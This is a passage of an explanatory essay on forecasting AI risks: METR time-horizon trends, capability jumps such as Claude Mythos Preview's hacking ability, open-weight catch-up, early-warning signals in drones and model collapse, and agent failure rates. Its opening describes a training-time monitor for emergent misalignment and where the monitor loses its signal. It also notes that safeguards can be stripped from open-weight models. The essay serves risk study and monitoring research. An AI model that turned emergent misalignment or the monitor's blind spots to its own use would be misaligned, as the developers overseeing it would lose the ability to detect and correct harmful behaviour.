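Companies can also try to detect a change quickly once it begins. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this for emergent misalignment in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Emergent misalignment occurs when further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Every ten training steps, the researchers gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its internal activity had shifted along seven directions associated with traits such as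 honesty and power-seeking. The monitor used these shifts to estimate the share of misaligned answers and raised an alarm if the estimate exceeded 6%.

In 20 of 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm went off by the time the measured share passed 6%. It did not go off in any of 12 harmless runs. The median lead time was zero steps, so the alarm detects the change rather than forecasting it. It could still let a company stop training soon after the change begins, without running expensive behavioural tests at every checkpoint.

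The monitor may need recalibration when the training method changes. In the main experiments, Nghiem and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters. When they updated all the parameters instead, the internal shift reached its full size within ten steps, so its size no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed.

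## Capability trends and jumps ahead of them

Companies rarely repeat a frontier training run, but they release new models every few months, so forecasters can track an ability from one model to the next and extrapolate the trend. In the earthquake analogy, the stress is a test score that tends to rise with each release, and the threshold is the score at which the ability becomes dangerous.

### How METR measures time horizons

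METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the time horizon: the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where there are no reliable times.
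2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than humans. The professionals start without background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need less time.

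*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That average is slower than the current rate, so either growth sped up during the period or the new tasks give lower readings than the old ones.

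METR needed new tasks because the best models had nearly exhausted the old ones. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the old set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR put that model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, which alone makes a forecast date uncertain by about 13 months at the present pace.

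### From a vague threshold to a window

Suppose experts think an ability becomes dangerous when the horizon reaches between 100 and 400 hours. That range spans two doublings, so the forecast window is about seven months wide at the present pace, and 14 months wide if the horizon doubles every seven months.

A seven-month window is narrow enough to plan around, and European rules already call for such estimates. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define tiers of systemic risk, mainly by what a model can do, and to estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must justify it and state their assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework,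 based mainly on the Code, with a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

The window is valid only if the trend continues. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months would reach 100 hours in June 2027 and 400 hours in January 2028. Doubling every seven months would reach those levels in December 2027 and February 2029. The two windows overlap by less than a month.

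### How changes in the trend have moved the date

Researchers have published several doubling times since early 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives seven months for the period since 2019, with a possible acceleration to four months in 2024. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives 210 days for the long run, 185 for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. The table applies these rates to a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, starting from the best model at each date.

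| Starting point | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 7 months (METR, since 2019) | June 2029 |
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 4 months (METR, possible pace in 2024) | August 2027 |
| 2.3 hours, August 2025 | 210 days (Greenblatt, long run) | February 2029 |
| 2.3 hours, August 2025 | 135 days (Greenblatt, 2025 only) | November 2027 |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months (Kinniment and colleagues) | August 2027 |

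A forecaster who used the long-run rate in March 2025 and the faster recent rate in November 2026 would have moved the predicted date 22 months earlier, while one who used the faster rate both times would not have moved it. But in early 2025 the faster rate was based on about a year of data, and nobody could be sure it would last. The choice of rate affected the date more than a fourfold uncertainty about the threshold would have.

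Measurement errors explain little of this spread. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less robust. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the present pace. But if experts set the danger threshold using the same tasks, the error cancels out because it shifts both numbers equally. The analysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could bias the doubling time too.

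Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of task length, as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved steadily, their horizons would have grown quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then more slowly.

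### Software tasks as a stand-in

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so progress on them may be unusually fast. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth.

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

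Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their models complete. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style figures are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, though these ratios are rough because the METR-style figures are estimates from another index. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so even if both horizons grew at the present pace, a danger threshold defined by real research work would arrive about 18 months later than one defined by test tasks. The delay could be longer because, according to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026.

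Performance on METR's software tasks may be a fairly good proxy for a danger such as automated hacking. It is a poorer proxy for the ability to run a research programme, because much of that work is choosing what to study.

### Scoring earlier forecasts

Several forecasters published numbers and dates that we can now check. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. In March, after Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

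Cotra's January forecast now looks better than the later correction. METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours, and six more weeks of growth at the present pace would raise it to about 35, still inside the original range. Reaching 100 hours by the end of the year would take almost two doublings in those six weeks. The change of tasks makes this comparison rough. Even so, Cotra seems to have revised the forecast too far, based on impressive demonstrations on unusually well-specified projects and one measurement with a very wide interval.

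Other forecasts from 2025 overestimated how fast AI would improve. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress published in April 2025, implied a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by the end of that August. That month, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so roughly half of the expected gain had occurred. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the time horizon could reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes.

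Forecasters underestimated how much AI progress would speed up in 2026. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, but said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the true figure is at the low end of METR's range, both forecasts were much less wrong.

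Lifland and colleagues then moved up their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers. In August, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would probably arrive during 2027. The forecasts moved by more than a year in under three months, which makes them hard to use for planning even if the new date proves correct.

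The software company Doubleword gave the most exact date, predicting in the title of *Prediction* that a frontier open-source language model would be released on 3 December 2026. That day has passed, and the best models anyone can download are still some months behind the frontier. There was reason to doubt the prediction in Doubleword's own data, where the average lag across 18 measures had stayed just under five months, with an almost flat trend line that would not reach zero soon.

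These forecasts are too few and too different from one another to calculate a meaningful success rate. Most also included no probability, so we cannot tell whether the forecasters were overconfident or unlucky.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A forecaster who knows the trend can still get a date wrong if one model is well above it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software, and described it as a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checks that claim by combining about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index and comparing the model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

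Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one organisations had 142% more serious vulnerabilities on record in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false positives in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned.

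The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, described the model as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI reports that the model completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10.

Suppose a company had expected this ability to reach a dangerous level in seven to 14 months and planned to have its defences ready in seven. After a jump equal to seven months of progress, the ability could have reached that level at any time from then on, before the defences were ready.

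Some of the jump may have been foreseeable to people who knew the model's size. *Claude Mythos #3* argues that Mythos was not a break in the trend given its size and the time since earlier models, although the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break of its own. Outsiders would still have lacked this warning, because companies rarely announce a model's size in advance. Size also could not explain the whole jump, because an early version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5 and the version released in April was much stronger.

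### ARC-AGI-3

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all of its puzzle environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

This rise was large, but nobody can say how many months ahead of trend it was, because the test was new and had no trend. A score near zero is also a poor guide to how close a model is to succeeding. Suppose a model starts at 1% and its odds of success double every month. Its score after two, four, six and eight months is 4%, 14%, 39% and 72%. This steady improvement would look like a jump, much as Schaeffer and colleagues argued about older tests. Someone who saw only the first two months might have expected the test to stay difficult for years.

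### Too few jumps for a rate

Even if forecasters can't date jumps, they could try to estimate a hazard rate. Epoch AI's cybersecurity trend covers about 17 months and includes one jump of six months or more ahead of the trend. If such jumps arrive at random, the 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from one every 56 years to nearly four a year. The chance of another in the next seven months is 34% at the observed rate, but ranges from 1% to 90% across that interval.

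A forecaster would need around 16 jumps to estimate the rate to within about 50%. At the observed rate, that would take more than 20 years, and the rate would have to stay the same throughout.

The one jump on record was also not chosen at random. Epoch AI studied Mythos Preview because people were already arguing about it, just as seismologists picked Parkfield partly because it looked regular. It is also uncertain whether the model was six months ahead, since the interval starts at three. Counting jumps in other abilities would add more models, but it would also require more decisions about what qualifies as a jump. Greenblatt, for example, saw no very large jumps in the first eight months of 2025, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

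It can also be hard to tell a jump from a faster trend. Mowshowitz writes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included, point to a faster trend instead.

The difference between the effects of a one-time jump and a faster pace grows with the distance to the threshold. Suppose a dangerous level is three doublings away and each doubling has been taking seven months, so the wait would be 21 months. A jump equal to seven months of progress cuts the wait to 14 months, and doubling the pace cuts it to about 10. If the level is six doublings away, the jump cuts the wait from 42 months to 35, but the faster pace cuts it to 21.

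### How long open-weight models take to catch up

After a closed model jumps in ability, it is easier to forecast when open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will have the same ability. As with aftershocks, this is because the trigger has already happened. Open-weight developers usually match a closed model's ability within months. People can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a company that restricts a dangerous closed model is mainly delaying access to the ability until open-weight models have it too.

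The lag depends on the ability and the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months on its general index of AI capability, and it gives four months for models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot access. The private figure may be more accurate if developers tune their models to public tests.

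The lag in hacking ability is somewhat longer than the general lag. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (August 2026) reported AISI's estimate of four to seven months. The latest figure, dated 16 October, is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in which the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored six to seven months behind the best closed models.

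Mythos Preview was released on 7 April 2026, so a lag of six to seven months would have ended between early October and early November. The October estimate isn't precise enough to show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up, because six to seven months before the estimate was published is mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes dates before and after the release.

Open-weight models could also take longer than usual to match a model that is far ahead of trend. If they follow the old trend with a lag of six to seven months, they would need another seven months to make up Mythos Preview's lead, and would match it in May or June 2027. The usual lag is more likely to hold if their developers copy whatever made the jump possible.

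Other models may already have been able to find flaws, as distinct from exploiting them, before Mythos Preview was released. Epoch AI notes a claim by the security startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

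## Drones that lose stability in flight

To predict when an event will happen from a trend, a forecaster needs to know roughly where the threshold is. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. A forecaster can use this to detect that a threshold is approaching even without knowing where it is. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) looked for critical slowing down in drones with damaged propellers.

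"Loss of control" here is the engineering term for a failure of the feedback that keeps a machine stable. It does not mean that an AI system has escaped human control.

A drone's flight controller repeatedly compares the drone's motion with the intended motion and adjusts the speed of each rotor. A chipped blade makes the drone vibrate, the vibration disturbs the motion sensors, and the controller overcorrects. As long as these overcorrections die out, the flight looks normal. With enough damage, each overcorrection causes a larger one, and the drone shoots upwards out of control. The damage may build up unnoticed until a small disturbance, such as a gust, sets off the failure.

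### Why recovery slows down

Let x be a drone's tilt away from level, measured at regular intervals, and suppose that

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + noise.

The noise is a new random push at each step, and a is the fraction of the tilt that remains one step later. As the drone approaches the edge of stability, a approaches 1. At a = 1 the effects of a push never fade, and above 1 they grow.

Slower recovery makes successive measurements more alike. Their correlation, known as the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals a. The fluctuations also get larger, because new pushes arrive before the old ones have faded. Each step multiplies the variance V by a², and the noise then adds its own variance σ². Once the fluctuations have settled to a constant size, V = a²V + σ², so

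V = σ² / (1 − a²).

| a | Steps until half of a push has faded | Variance, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) explain in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that systems recover more slowly from small disturbances near many kinds of tipping point, including those where the system jumps to a completely different state. This gradual slowing can therefore give warning of a sudden failure.

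### The flight experiments

Van Beers and colleagues cut 10% or 15% off a propeller blade and had the drone hover, fly in circles and follow rectangular routes, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. This drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding conditions. They recorded 247 flights of about a minute each and calculated the autocorrelation of each rotor's speed over windows of 0.6 seconds.

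At 10% damage, the drone still followed its route almost as closely as an undamaged one, but the autocorrelation had already risen slightly. The researchers took the median autocorrelation for each rotor in each flight and compared damaged flights with healthy ones. A randomly chosen median from a flight with 10% damage had a 59% chance of being higher than one from a healthy flight, and at 15% damage the chance was 76%. If damage had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

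The study sets no alarm level, so it gives no false-alarm rate. As a rough estimate, an alarm that goes off for 5% of healthy values would go off for only about 9% of values at 10% damage and 26% at 15% damage. This assumes that the healthy and damaged values follow bell curves of equal width. A real monitor could probably do better by comparing each rotor with its own past, because these figures combine all four rotors and most of the rise comes from the damaged one.

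Detecting such a small change takes a lot of data. At 15% damage, the autocorrelation typically rose by 0.027 from a baseline of about 0.5. The random error in an estimate from n measurements is roughly √((1 − a²)/n), where a is the autocorrelation. For one window of 300 measurements, the error is 0.05, which is larger than the rise. A one-minute flight provides about 30,000 measurements, which reduces the error to 0.005.

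The signal also depended on which rotor was damaged. At 15% damage, the figure was 83% for the rear rotors and 70% for the front ones, compared with 76% overall, probably because the battery sits at the back and makes the rear rotors work harder. At 10% damage to a front rotor, the rise was not statistically significant.

Van Beers and colleagues flew a second, human-piloted drone 120 times. Its autocorrelation also rose with damage. Its software relies less on the sensors that vibration disturbs, and it could still hover with 55% damage, so the amount of damage alone is a poor indicator of how close a drone is to failure.

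### Nearness to the edge does not give a date

A rise in autocorrelation shows that a drone has become less stable, but van Beers and colleagues caution that it doesn't directly show how close the drone is to the threshold. The method also requires a baseline recorded while the drone is healthy. If the drone was already near the threshold when engineers recorded the baseline, it might fail before autocorrelation rose noticeably.

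The experiments can't provide a lead time in minutes, because the damage stayed fixed during each flight and all 247 flights ended without a crash. To forecast when a drone will fail, an engineer would also need to know how fast damage accumulates. Suppose a blade loses 1% of its length per hour of flight and the threshold is between 15% and 30%. The load-and-threshold model then predicts failure between 15 and 30 hours of flight. This 15-hour window is two-thirds as long as the 22.5 hours to its midpoint, so it is a poor timing forecast, but a good reason to land the drone and inspect it.

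Within that window, the moment of failure depends on when a strong enough disturbance arrives. *Tipping points* (Ditlevsen and Johnsen, 2010) illustrates this with a simulation in which a system moves steadily towards its edge but jumps before reaching it, because ordinary noise is enough to push it over.

### Three routes to collapse

Slowing down gives a warning only if the system approaches its edge gradually. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three routes to a sudden change:

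- **A slow approach to the edge.** Conditions change gradually until the system's stable state disappears. Recovery slows down along the way, so a warning is possible.
- **A large random shock.** The system is as stable as ever, but an unusually strong push knocks it out of its normal state. Its earlier fluctuations contain no warning.
- **A change too fast to follow.** A stable state still exists, but it moves faster than the system can follow.

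As an example of the last route, suppose a drone follows a moving target at a speed proportional to the gap between them, 2 metres per second for every metre it is behind. If the target moves at 1 metre per second, the drone settles half a metre behind. If its camera loses the target beyond a gap of one metre, the drone fails once the target exceeds 2 metres per second. Its ability to close a gap never weakened, so its autocorrelation would have given no warning. Damage that halved this ability would also halve the fastest speed the drone could follow, so a drone that has become slower to close gaps is also more vulnerable to this route.

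Ditlevsen and Johnsen found evidence of random shocks in an ice core that records repeated jumps between cold and warm climates during the last ice age. Neither variance nor autocorrelation rose significantly before the jumps. The waiting times between jumps also fit a constant hazard, so the record supports an estimate of the hazard rate but not predictions of when jumps will occur. Ditlevsen and Johnsen conclude that early detection of such shifts "might be wishful thinking".

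### False alarms and hidden warnings

Ditlevsen and Johnsen also argue that variance and autocorrelation must rise together to count as a warning. In the formula for V, stronger noise raises the variance even if a stays the same. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) tested this on six simulated systems. Half of the runs approached a tipping point, while in the rest only the noise increased. For most of the systems, variance distinguished the two kinds of run about as well as chance. A neural network did much better by detecting flickering, in which a system switches back and forth between two states before settling in the new one, but it missed the flickering in two of five real-world records.

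The opposite error is to assume that a system without a warning signal is safe. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show that measuring the wrong quantity can hide the signal until very late. In their model, the variance of the relevant quantity is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance to the edge of stability. An alarm set to a 50% rise in variance goes off with 44% of the original distance left. If the measurements also contain unrelated fluctuations with ten times the initial variance, the relevant variance must reach 6.5 times its initial value to raise the total by 50%, and the alarm goes off with only 2.4% of the distance left.

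Both problems matter outside simulations. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied ten honeybee colonies, five of which had a mite infestation and eventually collapsed. Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, but they also rose in healthy colonies. The chance that a collapsing colony showed a stronger upward trend than a healthy one was 32% to 53% for variance and 38% to 48% for autocorrelation. These figures, which are the same kind as the 59% and 76% for drones, are no better than guessing. A falling average temperature did slightly better, at 57% to 66%, though ten colonies are too few for precise estimates.

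Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a bee colony's decline. A year of data never gave a lasting, statistically significant signal, and even under ideal conditions such a signal took about 1,600 days to appear. A drone recovers from a push within a fraction of a second, so a minute of flight contains many recoveries to measure. A colony changes so slowly that the seasons and the mites may alter its condition before enough data accumulates.

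### Models trained on their own output

Some AI training also involves feedback. If a company trains each new model partly on text from the previous one, words the old model overused can become even more common, until the output loses most of its variety. Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that this collapse happens without critical slowing down.

In their model, P(s) is the share of the output made up of token s, and each generation changes it to

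new P(s) = (1 − β) × P(s)^α / Z + β / N.

N is the number of possible tokens, β is the share of outside data, and Z makes the shares add up to 1. α is 1 divided by the sampling temperature, and temperatures below 1 make a model favour its most likely tokens. A small imbalance between tokens grows from one generation to the next if α exceeds 1/(1 − β). In Truong and Truong's main example, the entropy of the output, a measure of its variety, drops by about 70% at this threshold. They reason that slowing down comes only before gradual transitions, so this abrupt one comes without warning.

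Their own equations imply otherwise. In them, each generation multiplies a small imbalance by (1 − β)α, which plays the same role as a in the drone example and reaches 1 exactly at the threshold. With 10% outside data, the threshold is at a temperature of 0.9. Lowering the temperature from 1.8 to 1.0 and then to 0.91 raises the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99. Each model learns from a random sample of text, which adds noise, and the effects of that noise should last longer as the temperature falls. An abrupt collapse doesn't prevent this, as Scheffer and colleagues explain for other tipping points.

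Truong and Truong have a stronger argument that developers may get no warning, which is that training may begin beyond the threshold, leaving no slow approach to detect. They calculate that common settings put α at 1.06 to 1.36 times its critical value, although their formula gives 1.00 at the lowest. A developer could still calculate the multiplier before training and estimate when the collapse will come. An imbalance that has to grow 100-fold would take about 15 generations at a multiplier of 1.36 and 79 at 1.06.

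These calculations may not apply to real language models. Truong and Truong assume that outside data contains every token equally often, so the "healthy" state in their theory is a model that produces random gibberish. They tested the theory on a two-layer network with only 50 tokens and found a threshold about 15% higher than predicted. They acknowledge earlier research showing that developers can prevent collapse by accumulating real data alongside the generated text.

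A developer could measure the multiplier directly instead of relying on the theory. Scheffer and colleagues suggest giving a system a small push and measuring how fast it recovers. For a language model, the developer could make a few words slightly too common in the training text and check how much of the excess remains in the next generation.

Other researchers report warning signs that don't depend on slowing down. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes a period in which a model's predictions lose variety while its test results stay stable or improve. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) covers a different kind of collapse, in language-model agents rewarded for accurate predictions. Its alarm combines several signs, including near-perfect predictions and a fall in the variety of the agent's outputs. With the rule fixed in advance, the alarm came 73, 53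 and 13 training steps before three new collapses. It gave at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 36%.

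## AI agents that fail partway through long tasks

Engineers can look for warning signs in a drone because its recovery slows as damage builds up. For an AI agent on a long task, the simplest candidate for something like the stress on a fault is the amount of work already done. Mistakes may pile up in the agent's notes, and a growing record of earlier steps may distract it. If so, the hazard, meaning the chance that an agent still working will fail at the next step, rises as the task goes on, and an operator could schedule a check before it gets too high. If the hazard is constant, knowing how far the agent has got doesn't help predict when it will fail. If the hazard falls, the agent is most likely to fail near the start.

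### The half-life model

With the constant hazard per minute of human time that Ord found in METR's data in 2025, an agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. If the half-life is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It is 90% reliable only on tasks of up to nine minutes, and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

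Ord explains these failures by treating a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task. Suppose a one-hour task consists of six ten-minute subtasks, and the agent has an 89% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the whole task is 0.89^6, or about 50%. A two-hour task has twelve subtasks, so the chance falls to about 25%. This reasoning assumes that agents rarely repair their earlier mistakes.

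Humans may be better than AI agents at getting through long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on METR's 1.5-hour tasks. If their chance of failing in each minute were constant, they would succeed on only about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

A half-life describes an agent's hazard rate but barely helps predict when a particular run will fail. With a half-life of one hour, 95% of failures occur between 2 minutes and 5.3 hours into the work.

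### Evidence for a falling hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every model, which means that an agent's hazard rate, its risk of failing at a given moment if it hasn't failed already, falls as a task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The next month, Ord reached the same conclusion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate.

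The table compares three values of k for someone who completes half of all one-hour tasks.

| Task length | k = 1 (half-life model) | k = 0.6 (AI agent) | k = 0.37 (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

With a lower k, long tasks succeed more often than the half-life model predicts, and short tasks fail more often. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but their predictions for short tasks differ greatly. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under METR's curve. An operator who needs 99% reliability therefore can't rely on either curve for a safe task length.

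### Easy and hard tasks

METR's data compare tasks of different lengths and record only whether each run succeeded. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such data can't show a hazard falling within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce exactly the same curve as a falling hazard would. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

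Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 12% |
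| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 9% |

The real chance of failing in the next hour stays at 8% on an easy task and 50% on a hard one. The apparent chance falls because nearly all the long tasks that succeed are easy.

Statisticians call an unobserved difference of this kind frailty. Real tasks can differ this much. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks from the same project that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once.

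Zhao shows that, under a standard model of frailty, the fitted Weibull shape is only a lower limit on the shape within a task. If the tasks differ enough, a fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard within each task that falls slightly, stays constant or rises steeply.

Under either explanation, the agent will complete 38% of new four-hour tasks from the same mix, but the explanation matters when deciding how to run the agent. Suppose an operator splits an eight-hour task into eight one-hour tasks that must all succeed. If all tasks are equally hard and the hazard falls during each one, each restart returns the agent to the period when it is most likely to fail, and the chance of success drops from 25% to 6%. Splitting would not change the chance of success if the hazard were constant, and would increase it if the hazard rose during each task.

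### Running the same task twice

Running each task twice can distinguish between these explanations. If the hazard within a task is constant, completing a four-hour task twice is as hard as completing an eight-hour task once, so in the example both runs would succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks. If instead all tasks are equally hard and the hazard falls during a run, the two runs are independent, and both would succeed on 38% × 38% = 15% of four-hour tasks.

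| Hazard within each task | Chance that both four-hour runs succeed |
|---|---|
| Falling | 15–25% |
| Constant | 25% |
| Rising | 25–38% |

A rising hazard would normally make success drop faster on long tasks. The overall curve can stay the same only if tasks differ more in difficulty, which makes two runs of the same task end the same way more often. The upper limit of 38% applies when the agent either always or never solves a given task.

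Zhao turns this into an estimate of k. Let task i have difficulty Z, so that the chance of completing it is exp(−Z × (t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. Two successes have probability exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k), which is the chance of completing a single task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over all tasks gives

chance that both runs succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t).

If two runs of a four-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a 5.7-hour task, the ratio of the task lengths is 1.41 and k is 2.

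Zhao cites a finding that when an agent ran the same METR task repeatedly, all its runs ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao also estimated k for models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. In METR's older set of 170 tasks, the 95% interval for k was entirely above 1 for all five such models, which points to a rising hazard. GPT-5's k was about 3.7, with an interval from 2.1 to 8.5. In the newer set of 228 tasks, the interval was above 1 for nine of ten models. None of Zhao's main analyses gave an interval entirely below 1, which would have supported Ord's conclusion.

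But the evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. When Zhao left out the tasks in the newer set whose lengths were only expert estimates, none of the ten intervals was entirely above 1. Runs launched together might also have similar results because of a shared server problem, which would make k look too high. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the intervals were still above 1 for all five models in the older set, but for only three of the five testable models in the newer one.

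### Harder first steps in longer tasks

Even perfect data on repeated runs would not test the assumption that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the start, success drops faster with length, and the estimate of k is too high. Zhao proves that researchers usually can't detect this problem from results recorded only at the end of tasks, because a model in which the assumption holds would fit those results equally well.

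Zhao therefore built tasks with identical beginnings. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and repeats this with the next entries. A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task, and a program can check every step. Each of four experiments used 100 new tasks and ran each task eight times at each length. Zhao fixed the design and main analysis before running the experiments but did not file the plans with an outside registry.

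| Experiment | Model | Steps requested | Drop in runs with all shared steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 15.5 percentage points |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points (two settings for randomness) |
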